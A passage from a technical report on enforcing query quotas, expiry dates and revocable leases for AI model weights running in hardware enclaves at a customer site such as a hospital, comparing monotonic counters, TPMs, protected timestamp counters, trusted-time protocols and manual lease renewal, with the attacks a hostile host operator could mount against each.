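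Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen (2023), in *T3E*, a system for telling the time inside enclaves, report that they found no official statement of why Intel withdrew the service. They pass on two guesses: a licensing problem with the Linux driver for the management engine, and Intel's turn towards servers, which run different management firmware. An Intel support employee gave the second reason on the company's forum, telling Mohit Kumar Jangid that Intel pulled the service everywhere because servers were the biggest market for SGX and lacked the engine. When Jangid asked whether this was a market decision and not a response to a security problem, the employee agreed. A forum reply is weak evidence of a company's motives, but this one fits the rest of the record.

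The same employee wrote that Intel no longer supported Platform Services on any platform. That conflicts with the support articles, in which Intel says the counters remained in the Windows developer kit and worked on Windows 10. The articles are the more formal source. The conflict will soon matter little, because Intel (2026) expects, in its March release notes, to end service updates for the Windows versions of the SGX developer kit and platform software by the end of 2026.

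The counters that remain on Windows have also lost some of their value as evidence. A developer's server could use Intel's attestation service to check whether the Platform Services on a customer's PC were genuine and up to date, until Intel shut the service down on 2 April 2025. A key broker would now need another way to check this.

### Ultra HD Blu-ray

Ultra HD Blu-ray playback on PCs already depended on SGX when Intel dropped it from consumer chips. The film studios' licence for player software requires hardware to protect the video during playback, and SGX was the only such method available on PCs, according to CyberLink, which makes the PowerDVD player. *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (gHacks, 2022) reported that by January 2022, Intel's datasheets for its 11th- and 12th-generation desktop processors described SGX as deprecated. Intel confirms that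 these discs won't play on 11th-generation or newer Core processors.

According to CyberLink's support page *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies*, some owners of older PCs also found that their discs stopped playing after they updated Windows and their Intel drivers, even though their processors still had SGX.

The protection failed closed, as the studios would have wanted, and the loss fell on people who had bought discs. A hospital with a 30-day licence runs little risk of this kind, but one that signs for five years should ask what happens if the chip maker retires the feature that the licence depends on. Refusing updates to keep the feature would be bad for the developer, because those updates also fix vulnerabilities that might let an operator reach the weights.

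### Confidential virtual machines

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two main technologies for confidential virtual machines on servers, arrived without a replacement for the trusted counters in the first SGX hardware. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly from Intel's research laboratory, states that neither TDX nor AMD SEV has such counters. The system it describes has to rely on a counter from a TPM, a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys), or a counter service. Sommer and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they built CVM-Store on AMD's SEV-SNP.

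CVM-Store gets its counter from an outside party that the virtual machine's user trusts. The software groups writes into epochs and reports each epoch to that party, at intervals that ranged from 1 to 281 milliseconds in tests. In its stricter mode, the software holds back further changes until the outside party confirms the current epoch, and a crash loses at most one epoch of data. In the faster mode, a crash can lose two epochs.

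Stored files lose recent work when an epoch is lost, but a licence record loses track of recent use, so the enclave has to wait for the outside party's confirmation before it answers, as with any protected count. At a few hundred milliseconds per batch, the wait is negligible.

Sommer and colleagues suggest that the trusted party could also be an SGX enclave on the same site, but note that SGX counters wear out within days under heavy use. Intel's server processors never had these counters, so the hospital would need an old Windows PC beside its server, and the whole licence would depend on that PC.

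Whoever runs the counter service therefore controls the link. The host can cut the connection but can't alter what passes over it. In CVM-Store, the user of the virtual machine also supplies the storage keys after every reboot. For a licence, the developer would have to take the user's place, because otherwise the hospital would be vouching for its own count. This would differ little from a lease, since if a confidential virtual machine must contact the developer at every restart and report every batch, the developer might as well keep the record.

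### TPMs

A TPM could keep the counter on the premises, and Intel itself points SGX developers who need counters to it. But the support employee told Jangid that "SGX never had a secure path to any TPM". Intel suggests that the enclave reach the TPM through an ordinary host program, which the operator controls.

Hamidy and colleagues show how an enclave can use a TPM through a host it doesn't trust. The TPM signs its replies, and a chain of certificates links its signing key to a root that the enclave accepts. A fresh random number in each request rules out replays. They use this channel for clock readings, but it could also carry counter readings. The host can still delay a reply, which is a serious problem for a clock but harmless for a counter.

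Suppose the enclave raises the counter before each batch and waits for an authenticated reply confirming that particular increment. It then requests a fresh reading and serves the batch only if the reading is 1,000 or less. Any reading requested after the *k*th increment must be at least *k*, so no increment after the thousandth leads to a served batch. The hospital therefore gets at most 1,000 batches, however long the host holds the replies and however many copies of the enclave it runs.

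The confirmation matters because if the enclave only checked that the counter had gone up since its last reading, two copies could detect the same increment and each serve a batch for it.

The operator might instead clear the TPM and set up another counter at zero. To prevent this, the enclave can create its counter with a random password and seal the password in the same file as the model key. A substitute counter won't have the password. The developer should also write the TPM's identity into the licence at delivery, so that the operator can't connect the enclave to a second TPM.

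All of this assumes a real TPM. Hamidy and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A discrete TPM is a chip of its own. Its manufacturer and the enclave control the two ends of the link, and the host sits in the middle. It is the best choice for the hospital, although an operator with tools can reach the wires between the chip and the processor.
- A firmware TPM runs on a processor that the machine already has. On Intel PCs it runs on the management engine, as a contributor points out in *Security Guarantees of SGX monotonic counter*, a discussion on Intel's forum. The developer therefore trusts the same engine that held the old SGX counters.
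- A virtual TPM is software that the host system runs. On the hospital's server, the operator could restore an old copy of it along with everything else. Moving it inside the confidential virtual machine would protect it from tampering, but its saved state would then need a counter of its own.

Before it releases the key, the broker has to check which kind of TPM it is dealing with by following the TPM's certificates back to a chip manufacturer that the developer trusts.

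TPMs are slow, but fast enough for this purpose. Hartono and colleagues put a TPM write at about 25 milliseconds and a read at about 15. Hamidy and colleagues timed signed clock readings on three machines, one with a dedicated chip and two with firmware TPMs. The averages ranged from 30 to 402 milliseconds, depending on the machine and the type of signature. Even the slowest average would add less than half a second to a batch that lasts the hospital 43 minutes.

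On this evidence, a discrete TPM with batches of 100 queries is the most practical local counter for a current server. The developer would have to put this design together, since neither Intel nor AMD supplies the connection between the TPM and the enclave.

### Replay-protected flash

The eMMC standard for flash storage, common in phones and small devices, has included a replay-protected memory block since version 4.4. The flash chip keeps a write counter that can only increase, and it shares a secret key with whatever is allowed to write to the block. The key's owner can set it only once.

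Hartono and colleagues model CRISP's counter on this kind of memory, using a small commercial device, the F-Secure USB Armory. A write takes about 20 milliseconds and a read about 4, and the counter can reach 2³² − 1, or roughly 4.3 billion. At one write a second it would last 136 years. An operator writing to it nonstop would still need about two years and eight months to exhaust it. That is enough for the hospital's enclave to count individual queries.

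Whoever installs the key controls the link. Hartono and colleagues assume that this party, either an enclave or the operator of the protected application, is trustworthy. That makes sense in their setting, where the operator is the victim of a rollback, but at the hospital the operator is the suspect. If he installs the key and keeps a copy, he can answer the enclave's requests himself with any number he likes.

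The developer could install the key instead and send the hospital a small USB device along with the encrypted weights. The enclave would receive the same key from the broker and accept readings only from that device. This resembles the dongles once sold with some software, but a pirate could remove the dongle check from an ordinary program and couldn't remove it from an enclave program that the broker has to approve. If the device breaks or is unplugged, the model stops. The developer would need a way to replace a broken device without granting a second quota.

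Hartono and colleagues also let an application continue while a counter update is pending, and provide a separate call that waits until the update is safe. As with CVM-Store's epochs, a licence enclave would have to wait every time.

### GPUs and Apple's chips

Some processors contain the right kind of memory, but their manufacturers reserve it for their own use. A GPU enclave receives the weights from the CPU enclave, so in the designs described so far the licence record stays on the CPU side and relies on whatever counter the CPU enclave can reach. Petrie's proposal for licensing chips would move the record into the GPU, but it depends on NVIDIA, which signs the firmware and would have to write the counter code. If NVIDIA did that, the link between the enclave and the counter would run inside a single chip without involving the host, which would be more secure than using a TPM.

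Apple already has something like this on its phones and computers. Its Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the device's keys, has an encrypted link to a storage chip that counts wrong passcode guesses. Apple writes the software at both ends. Other companies can ask the Secure Enclave to hold a key for them, but they can't run their own programs in it or create counters there. Vinjam and Narukulla list it among the hardware that could enforce a model licence. It can tie a key to one device, but enforcing a quota would require Apple to open the counter to other companies.

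## Can an enclave tell the time when the host controls the clock?

A hospital's 30-day licence might end on a fixed date, such as 30 March, or after 30 days of running time. The enclave has to know the date to enforce the first kind, but only how long it has run to enforce the second. Hamidy and colleagues call the date a time point and the elapsed time a duration. Most clocks inside a computer count from some event, such as the last time the machine started, so they can measure a duration unaided but can give the date only if someone supplies a trustworthy starting point.

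The query quota needs no clock, and a lease only requires the enclave to measure a duration. *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021), a system for leases inside SGX enclaves, starts from the same observation about leases. A fixed end date that the enclave enforces by itself is the most demanding limit, because the enclave needs a trustworthy date at every start and a timer to keep that date current.

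The operator gains if the enclave's clock is behind or runs slow. A fast clock ends the licence early, which hurts the hospital but not the developer.

### Clocks the host can set or delay

The operator can set an ordinary operating system's clock to any date. Confidential virtual machines move the operating system inside the enclave, but the system may still get the date from outside. According to Intel's security specification for Linux on TDX, a virtual machine without a remote time server falls back on Linux's real-time clock, which Intel's engineers haven't hardened against a hostile host. Elena Reshetova, an Intel engineer, told the Linux developers that she would like to disable this clock, but that this would break dates on any machine without a time server.

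Linux also defaults to a host-controlled time source called kvmclock when it runs on KVM, a common hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). A start-up option disables kvmclock, and the key broker can refuse any machine that lacks this option.

The processor's timestamp counter (TSC) makes a better stopwatch. On recent Intel chips this register goes up at a fixed rate, whatever the speed of the processor's cores. The first SGX enclaves could read it only through the operating system. Newer ones read it directly, but the operating system can still overwrite it whenever it interrupts the enclave. A hypervisor has two more controls, which Dadhania (2023) describes in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*. In simplified form, an ordinary virtual machine reads

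value = ratio × real counter + offset

and the hypervisor sets both the ratio and the offset. If it halves the ratio, 30 days on the enclave's counter take 60 real days.

Intel's Platform Services, which Intel has since withdrawn from Linux, offered SGX enclaves a clock as well as counters. The call `sgx_get_trusted_time` returned the number of seconds since a reference point, measured by the battery-backed clock in the management engine. Cen and Zhang meant it for time limits on machines that couldn't reach a time server. The call also returned an epoch value that changed if, for example, someone replaced the battery, so an enclave could tell when two readings couldn't be compared. An enclave still needed a remote server to get the calendar date.

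The host carried the clock's replies and could delay them. If the enclave requested the time on day 29 and the operator delivered the reply on day 200, the enclave would read day 29. A user called SunnySun raised this attack on Intel's support forum, and a support employee answered that an enclave should compare the epoch values of two readings. That comparison shows that both readings came from the same clock, but not how old they are. Enforcing expiry requires proof that no more than a certain time has passed. Trach and colleagues point out that any clock reached through the operating system can prove only that at least a certain time has passed.

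Hamidy and colleagues compare several attempts to fix this. TimeSeal (2019) ran several counting threads between readings, which made it harder for the host to delay the right one. It took its basic time from Intel's call, so it can't work after that service ends.

The T3E system uses a TPM as its clock. During setup, the enclave gets the true date from an outside time authority and records how far the TPM's clock differs from it. It then requests one signed TPM reading after another. Because the host can delay these replies, T3E limits the number of uses per reading to roughly the time between readings divided by the time one use takes.

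Limiting the enclave's output per TPM reading would work well for a language model. Suppose each reading takes 0.4 seconds and the model writes 50 words a second. The enclave releases 20 words per reading and then waits for the next one. An operator who delays a reading by a week gets only 20 words that week. To run the model at full speed, the operator has to deliver the readings on time, which keeps the enclave's clock accurate.

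In *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025), Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne object that the right number of uses is hard to choose because it varies with the program, the workload and the hardware. They also doubt that users can reliably notice the slowdown that a delay causes. Neither objection matters much at the hospital, because a model generates text at a fairly steady rate and the developer doesn't need anyone to notice the attack as long as it gains the operator almost nothing.

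Their remark about the TPM's speed is more serious. The owner of a TPM can configure it to run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow, and at the slowest setting a 30-day licence lasts 44 days. A TPM's clock also stops when the chip has no power, so if the hospital switches the server off for two weeks, the clock falls two weeks behind.

### Signed time from the network

An enclave can get the true date from a remote time server. Protocols such as NTPsec and Roughtime let it check that a reply came from the server, but the operator can still delay the reply.

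The standard network time protocol, NTP, estimates how far a clock is off from four times. The computer sends its request at *T*₁ and gets the reply at *T*₄ by its own clock, and the server receives the request at *T*₂ and answers at *T*₃ by the server's clock. The correction is

*θ* = (*T*₂ − *T*₁ + *T*₃ − *T*₄) / 2

This formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If the operator holds the reply for ten minutes, *T*₄ is ten minutes later and *θ* is five minutes too low, so the enclave's clock is set five minutes slow. A longer delay would put it further behind.

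For an expiry date, the enclave can avoid this error by assuming the worst. The server wrote *T*₃ after the enclave sent its request, so when the reply arrives

true time ≤ *T*₃ + (*T*₄ − *T*₁)

The developer's licence server can provide a timestamp. The enclave program already contains the server's public key, so the enclave can verify the timestamp without first checking a certificate, which would require knowing the date. The enclave should then set its clock to the latest time it could be, allowing for any delay in receiving the timestamp. If the operator delays the timestamp by ten minutes, the licence expires up to ten minutes early, which harms only the operator.

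The rule still relies on the enclave's own measurement of *T*₄ − *T*₁, so signed network time establishes the date only for an enclave that can already measure elapsed time accurately.

### Counters the host cannot change

Current server processors can provide that stopwatch to confidential virtual machines. AMD's feature is called Secure TSC. The virtual machine's counter is

value = scale × raw counter + offset

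as before, but the processor keeps the scale and the offset in encrypted memory that belongs to the virtual machine. The raw counter runs from the moment the processor was last reset and ignores any attempt to write to it. The host requests a frequency when it launches the virtual machine, and from then on, as Dadhania writes in the Linux code that supports the feature, it can't alter the parameters. If the host tries to intercept readings of the counter, Linux treats this as grounds to terminate the virtual machine, according to Dadhania (2025).

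In *Not So Secure TSC*, Juffinger, Neela and Gruss tested Secure TSC on AMD processors and confirmed that writing to the ordinary counter or changing the processor's base frequency had no effect on the protected counter. The title refers to a side effect of the feature, which lets two virtual machines find out whether they share a server by comparing their counters.

The hospital's enclave still has to convert ticks to seconds correctly. AMD's chips report a nominal frequency that, according to Dadhania, typically differs from the real one by about 0.2 percent. Linux used the nominal frequency until developers fixed the flaw described in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-38508*. The virtual machine's clock ran slow, so its timers appeared to fire too early. A clock that runs 0.2 percent slow adds about three minutes to a 24-hour lease and 86 minutes to a 30-day licence.

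On Intel's TDX, software called the TDX module manages the timestamp counter and prevents the host from tampering with it. The host does choose the counter's frequency, between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz, when it creates the virtual machine, according to a passage of the specification quoted by the Linux developer Thomas Gleixner. That choice doesn't distort the time, because Linux can read the frequency from a value that the module guarantees. Jun Nakajima of Intel explains that if the host alters the processor's counter adjustment, the virtual machine fails to resume and the host gets an error. The host also can't reach the memory that holds the counter's offset.

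Neither feature supplies the date. Intel describes the TDX counter as "not necessarily matching real time" and recommends a remote, authenticated time server. AMD's raw counter measures how long the processor has been running, and the TDX counter starts from zero when the host creates the virtual machine. After a restart, the enclave can't tell from either counter whether it was off for one minute or three weeks.

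The hospital's enclave can enforce the end date of 30 March if it gets a signed time from the developer's server at every start and uses the protected counter from then on. If the hospital's server never connects to an outside network, the closest limit the enclave can enforce is 30 days of running time. A lease avoids the problem because a restarted enclave has to get a new lease anyway.

### Keeping time inside SGX

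An SGX enclave has no protected counter, but the host can tamper with the CPU's timestamp counter only while the enclave isn't running. T-Lease therefore counts only the time the enclave runs without interruption.

When the host interrupts an enclave, the processor saves the enclave's place in the program to a reserved spot in memory. T-Lease writes a zero there beforehand, so finding a different value later means the enclave was interrupted. The enclave could have been stopped for a second or a month, so it must renew its lease before it does anything else. It must send the request and receive the reply without interruption, because otherwise the reply might be old.

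The host might also have changed the counter's speed. To check for this, T-Lease times six uses of the processor's random-number generator, whose speed doesn't depend on how fast the cores are running. In tests, the check took between about 7,000 and 10,500 ticks. Trach and colleagues found that this natural variation gave the host a good chance of escaping detection if it slowed the counter by about 40 percent or sped it up by 45 percent.

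Reading the T-Lease clock takes about 30 nanoseconds, compared with 145 to 220 milliseconds for a TPM, so it suits machines that share a data centre. It would work poorly for the hospital. On a machine that Trach and colleagues had tuned to reduce interruptions, an enclave ran for an average of only 15 milliseconds between interruptions, or 650 milliseconds at the highest priority. Even at 650 milliseconds, the enclave would have to renew its lease with the developer's server about 130,000 times a day. Any break in the connection would stop the model, however long the lease was meant to last.

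Triad, which builds on T-Lease's timekeeping code, reduces the need for outside contact by having three enclaves share a clock. Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023), in *Triad*, describe how it works:

1. Each enclave reads its own TSC several times per millisecond and stores the time.
2. After an interruption, it marks its stored time as unreliable and stops giving out the time.
3. It requests the time from one of the other two enclaves. If their times are unreliable too, it contacts an outside time server.
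4. If the time it receives is later than its own, it adopts that time. If it is earlier, the enclave keeps its own time and adds the smallest possible step, so its clock never goes backwards.

During a 500-second test, the enclaves read their own counters about 300 million times, got the time from one another about 1,700 times and contacted the outside server once. In a sample run, the three clocks had average errors of less than a millisecond, and the largest error was about 28 milliseconds. Fernandez and colleagues didn't test the system against an attacker.

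### How one machine misled the others

Bettinger and colleagues tested their own implementation of Triad, since Triad's code isn't public. They attacked the way an enclave learns how many TSC ticks make a second. The enclave sends some requests that the time server answers immediately and some that it answers after waiting one second. The network delay is about the same for both and cancels out, so the difference in ticks should equal one second's worth.

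The operator can't read the encrypted requests, but he can recognise the slow ones by how long the answers take. If he delays only those answers by another 0.1 seconds, the enclave counts 1.1 seconds of ticks as one second. In the test, the enclave calculated 3,191 million ticks per second instead of 2,900 million, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. Delaying only the immediate answers made the clock gain 113 milliseconds every second.

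The fast clock's error then spread to the other machines. Whenever an honest enclave was interrupted, it got the time from the others and adopted any time later than its own. The honest clocks kept jumping forward to the false time and could pass it on to still other machines. The enclaves contact the outside server only when all of them have been interrupted at once, so the error could last indefinitely. If several hospitals shared a Triad group, one of them could end the others' licences early.

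The slow clock is the greater risk to the developer. Its error doesn't spread to other clocks, and each interruption resets it to match the honest clocks, which kept it within about 150 milliseconds in one test. But the operator controls the interruptions. Bettinger and colleagues reserved a processor core for the timekeeping thread, so most interruptions came more than five minutes apart, and the slow clock drifted uncorrected in between. An operator who prevented interruptions could keep the clock slow indefinitely.

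Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2026), in *TriHaRd*, redesigned the protocol to stop both attacks:

- An enclave measures its counter's speed over a long period, such as 100 seconds, and then makes only small corrections, so short delays matter much less.
- Enclaves compare clocks with one another but never adopt another's time.
- An enclave marks its own time as unreliable after at most about 1.5 seconds, even without an interruption.
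- It can give out the time again only if its clock agrees with the outside server and with enough other enclaves, and those enclaves must also report that they agree with it.

The design tolerates *f* hostile machines out of 2*f* + 1, so three enclaves can tolerate one. Without attacks, the clocks stayed within one millisecond of the reference. Under a slowing attack, the hostile machine's clock stayed within 130 microseconds, while Triad's clock lost 93 milliseconds per second in the same test. The attack also made the hostile machine's clock unavailable 40 percent of the time. An enclave with a fast clock failed the comparisons and stopped giving out the time.

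These attack tests ran on a single computer, and some of the attacker's changes to the counter came from code inside the enclave. The bigger obstacle is that if the hospital runs all three machines, TriHaRd's limit on hostile machines fails and the operator can slow all three. Each enclave also has to contact the outside time server about once a minute, and a hospital with such a connection could renew a lease instead. TriHaRd is designed for SGX and is meant to match the timekeeping of confidential virtual machines with less code to trust. A large model will probably run in a confidential virtual machine already, where the protected counter does the same job more simply.

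### How much a slow clock adds to a lease

The lease protocol guarantees that a model stops within one lease term of revocation, if the enclave's stopwatch is accurate. Let *r* be the speed of the stopwatch as a fraction of true speed, so that it advances by *r* seconds in every real second. An enclave with a lease of length *L* stops when its stopwatch shows *L*, and by then the real time elapsed is *L*/*r*. The developer's server grants nothing after the revocation at time *R*, so

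end of use ≤ *R* + *L*/*r*

At *r* = 0.9, a 24-hour lease lasts about 26.7 hours. If the speed varies, the bound holds with the lowest value of *r*.

| Clock | Speed *r* | Real length of a 24-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit of NTP's tolerance | 0.999985 | 24 hours and 1.3 seconds |
| Triad without an attack, if the error makes it slow | 0.99989 | 24 hours and 10 seconds |
| AMD's Secure TSC with the nominal frequency | 0.998 | 24 hours and 3 minutes |
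| Triad under the slowing attack | 0.909 | 26.4 hours |
| TPM at its slowest setting | 0.675 | 35.6 hours |
| TSC slowed by as much as T-Lease's speed check may miss | 0.6 | 40 hours |

The developer can correct for a slow clock by granting a shorter lease. If *r* could be as low as 0.9, a 21.6-hour lease ensures that the model stops within 24 real hours. If the licence allows only one running copy, the server must also wait *L*/*r*, rather than *L*, after the last grant before it admits a replacement.

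Trach and colleagues calculate that T-Lease needs a correction factor of 2.64, but use 2 in their experiments. The correction covers timing errors at both ends of the lease, because an attacker may also control the machine that grants it. A developer can trust the clock on its own server, so it only needs to correct for the enclave's error.

No correction works unless *r* has a known minimum. The researchers chose the 0.1-second delay in the attack on Triad, and a one-second delay would have halved the clock's speed. An SGX enclave that simply trusts the TSC is more vulnerable, because the host can set the counter back during every interruption and keep the lease from ever ending.

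The developer can also measure *r* during normal use by putting a timestamp in each signed grant. If two grants are 12 hours apart by the server's clock but 10.8 hours apart by the enclave's, the enclave's clock is running at about 0.9 of true speed, and the enclave can stop. If the enclave rejects any reply that takes more than a minute, network delays can distort this measurement by at most about 0.3 percent.

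The measurement is most useful in a confidential virtual machine, where the host can't change the counter's speed after launch. In an SGX enclave, the operator could wait until the developer revoked the licence before slowing the counter, when there would be no further grant to compare it with.

### Freezing the enclave

A frozen enclave can't stop itself when its lease ends, so it has to check the time after it resumes and before it releases any output. If a confidential virtual machine has a protected counter, the counter keeps running while the host holds the machine frozen, so the first reading after it resumes includes the time it was frozen. An SGX enclave can't rely on such a reading and has to contact the server again. AEX-Notify, a feature of recent Intel processors, runs code chosen by the developer whenever an SGX enclave resumes, so the enclave can't continue without detecting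 the interruption.

The enclave must read the clock itself rather than wait for a timer interrupt. Intel warns in its specification that on TDX the host controls the timer, so an operator could withhold the interrupt.

The host can also freeze the enclave after it checks that its lease is valid but before it computes an answer. If an operator let it resume three months later, the model would compute one more answer under an expired lease. T-Lease closes this gap with Intel TSX, a processor feature that cancels the check if an interruption occurs before the output leaves. Hamidy and colleagues note that Intel has deprecated TSX.

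A developer can make freezing the enclave useless to the operator by having it check the time after computing each piece of the answer and before releasing it. If the operator freezes the enclave after the check, he gets only text that the model wrote while the lease was valid, and he could have delayed that text anyway by holding it, encrypted, on the network. A GPU may finish work it received before the freeze, but the result still has to pass the check before it leaves the enclave.

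The host can stop only the enclave thread that keeps the time, while the threads that answer queries continue running with an old stored time. In TriHaRd, a request for the time succeeds only after the timekeeping thread has advanced its stored value. In a confidential virtual machine, each thread that releases text can read the protected counter itself, so there is no separate timekeeping thread for the host to stop.

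## What happens when the recipient goes offline?

A protected counter lets the hospital's enclave measure how long ago the developer last renewed its lease, but the enclave can't determine why no renewal has come since. Suppose it requests a renewal on the evening of day 12 and gets no answer. A digger may have cut the cable, or the developer may have revoked the licence at noon and the operator may have disconnected the network to block the refusal. The enclave sends the same request and receives nothing in both cases, so a program that keeps running through a cable fault will also keep running if the operator hides a revocation this way.

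Let *G* be the longest outage that the model always survives. No program the developer writes can guarantee revocation in less time than *G*. The operator can disconnect the server just after a renewal, and the developer can revoke the licence a moment later. Throughout *G*, the enclave receives exactly what it would receive in a genuine outage, so it keeps answering queries.

The lease protocol comes close to this limit. If the enclave renews a lease of length *L* at intervals of *p*, the model stops within *L* of a revocation. It keeps running through any outage shorter than *L* − *p*, the time left on the lease if the connection fails just before a renewal. With frequent renewals these two times are almost equal, so allowing the hospital one more day offline can delay the developer's revocation by another day.

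NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its guidance for running sealed models on a customer's machines, leaves the network under the operator's control. The failure table in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists an unavailable key service and a refusal by the release policy in the same row.

### Choosing a lease term

The delays in the table are for an enclave that renews halfway through each lease and stops at once if it receives a signed refusal. A slow clock would lengthen them in proportion.

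| Lease term | Longest revocation delay | Average delay if the operator blocks the refusal | Average delay if the refusal gets through | Three-day outage at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | Model stops within the hour and stays off for about 71 hours |
| 1 day | 1 day | 18 hours | 6 hours | Model stops after 12 to 24 hours and stays off for 48 to 60 |
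| 30 days | 30 days | 22.5 days | 7.5 days | Model keeps running |
| 1 year | 1 year | 9 months | 3 months | Model keeps running |

The hospital's licence lasts only 30 days, so revoking it early would have almost no effect under a 30-day lease. The last two rows are relevant to a customer that signs for several years.

The developer can choose the renewal interval separately from the lease term. An enclave with a seven-day lease that renews every hour survives any outage of up to six days and 23 hours. If the hospital stays connected, a revocation takes effect within an hour. Only an operator who disconnects the enclave can keep running the model until the lease expires. This seems better than renewing at half-term, because honest customers with a faulty model lose it quickly and the long delay applies only to dishonest ones.

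Some software keeps working for a grace period after its permission lapses. A hostile operator can use all of that time, so a one-day lease with a seven-day grace period gives him eight days.

Google already sells products with very short and fairly long limits on time offline. Google Cloud offers Gemini 2.5 Flash in confidential virtual machines on a customer's own eight-GPU server, which regularly exchanges a signal, called a heartbeat, with Google to maintain attestation. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google describes this as a security check, but it could presumably withhold the heartbeat to stop a customer's model.

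Google Cloud's *Survivability mode* lets ordinary programs on its connected clusters run for up to seven days without a connection, although Google can't update the software or repair the hardware during that time. Google's datasheet for the software-only version gives the same limit, and Google Cloud advises customers not to plan on routinely running that version disconnected. In a week-long outage, a hospital's scheduling software could keep running for more than six days after its Gemini model stopped.

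### Other signals, sensors and offline allowances

A second communication channel makes accidental outages rarer. If the hospital's cable and mobile link each fail 1 percent of the time, and independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for the cable alone. The hospital could then accept a shorter lease. A single storm could take out both links, so the actual downtime may be higher. The operator can also unplug both, so the second channel doesn't help the enclave distinguish an accident from a deliberate disconnection.

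A radio or satellite broadcast would suit a hospital that lets no data out of the building. The developer would broadcast a signed, dated list of valid licences, and each lease would run from the date on the list, not from when the list arrived. An operator could not extend a lease by recording a broadcast and playing it back later, provided that the enclave had received the true date at startup and kept it current with a protected counter. The enclave would still have to contact the developer for the model key after a restart. If the operator covered the antenna, the enclave would stop when the lease from its last list expired.

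Tamper sensors can detect that someone has opened the server's case, but an operator can take the server offline without opening it, by cutting a network cable outside the server or adding a rule to the hospital's firewall. Sensors could still make a developer more willing to grant a long lease, because they make it harder to attack the chip while the server is offline. They also cause false alarms, for example when a technician opens the case to replace a fan.

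A cap on offline queries is more useful because it limits what the operator can gain from the delay. At its normal rate, the hospital makes 10,000 queries in three days. The developer could grant a 30-day lease that allows 10,000 queries between renewals. The hospital could then get through a three-day outage at full use, or a 30-day outage at 333 queries a day. A dishonest operator could keep using the model for up to 30 days without renewing, but could make no more than 10,000 queries.

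The developer could cut the allowance further by reserving offline use for urgent work. At 500 queries a day, a three-day outage would need only 1,500. The enclave can keep this count in memory, since a restart also erases the model key and the enclave must then get it from the developer again. A smaller allowance helps most when harm grows with the amount of use, and offers little protection if a single answer could do serious damage.

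### Renewing a lease by hand

A hospital whose server never connects to an outside network can still renew its lease, because the messages are short enough for a person to carry. Some proposals for licensing chips rely on the same method.

1. At delivery, the developer's server checks the enclave's attestation and supplies the model key, as in an ordinary lease. A technician carries both messages on a USB stick.
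2. When a renewal is due, the enclave generates a random number *N*ₑ, starts its stopwatch and shows the number on a screen. An 80-bit number takes 16 characters in an alphabet of 32.
3. The technician copies the number, leaves the room and enters it with the licence number on the developer's website.
4. The server checks that the licence is still valid, records the grant and signs a reply that contains *N*ₑ.
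5. The technician carries the reply back. The enclave checks the signature and the number, then extends the lease to one full term after the moment it showed the challenge.

The server needs no new attestation at step 4 because the reply contains no key. An operator who made up his own number would get a signed reply that no enclave would accept.

A common type of digital signature is 64 bytes long, or 103 characters in the same alphabet, which is too much to type reliably but fits easily in a QR code. For a reply that someone can read out over the phone, the server and the enclave can agree on a secret *K* at delivery. The reply is then

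code = first 80 bits of MAC(*K*, *N*ₑ)

where MAC is a message authentication code, a hash that nobody can calculate without the secret. The code takes 16 characters, the same as the challenge.

The model still stops within one lease term of a revocation. A three-hour trip uses up three hours of the hospital's new lease. Collecting many challenges on day 1 doesn't help the operator, because every lease he obtains with them runs from day 1.

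Slow delivery weakens one check on the enclave's clock. With a three-hour trip and a week between renewals, delays could distort the developer's measurement of the clock's speed by about 1.8 percent, compared with 0.3 percent when replies arrive within a minute. The number of trips also limits how short the lease can be. Renewing halfway through each lease takes about 24 trips a year with a 30-day lease, 104 with a weekly one and 730 with a daily one.

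The hospital may worry that the developer's program could hide patient data in the "random" number. At 80 bits per renewal and 104 renewals a year, the program could leak about one kilobyte a year this way. If even that is unacceptable, the hospital could have the enclave mix in random digits supplied by hospital staff, using a method both sides can check.

Renewal by phone is also the best answer to an ordinary network failure. If a digger cuts the network cable of a hospital with a one-day lease, staff can keep the model running through a three-day outage with about six calls from a mobile phone. If the developer has revoked the licence, it won't give them a renewal code. The enclave still can't determine why the connection is down, but it doesn't need to, because the hospital can reach the developer another way. The developer has to answer calls day and night for this to work. A hospital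 that can't reach the developer by any means still loses the model when the lease ends.

### Power cuts during an outage

A long lease doesn't protect the hospital from a power cut if the developer's server holds the record, because the enclave loses the model key and has to attest again to get it back. If a storm takes out both the power and the network, the model stays off until the connection returns, even with 29 days left on the lease. The attestation is kilobytes long, too much to read over the phone, so someone would have to carry files to a working connection to restart the model sooner.

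Google's clusters have the same weakness. If a machine reboots while its cluster is disconnected, it can't rejoin until the connection returns, because it can't refresh its authentication key. Google Cloud lets customers choose an "offline reboot window" in which a machine may rejoin anyway.

The enclave can seal the model key and the hours already used, then restart by itself, if it has a counter that the operator can't reset. If the power fails ten hours into a 24-hour lease, the enclave can run for the remaining 14 hours after it restarts. It should mark each hour as used before the hour begins, as it would with a batch of queries.

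Neither the counter nor the processor's protected clock records how long the power was off, so the operator could shut the server down for three weeks and then use his 14 hours. The developer's guarantee would change from "the model stops within 24 hours of revocation" to "the model runs for at most 24 more hours, on any date". That may be enough if the developer cares about the amount of misuse, but not if the aim is to take an outdated model out of service. Allowing only one offline restart per lease would not help, because the operator needs only one to delay using his hours.

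Without a counter, the key should stay in memory, because rolling back after each reboot would restore the full lease. A battery and a generator, which a hospital probably has anyway, solve most of the problem more cheaply.

### The Gemini appliance

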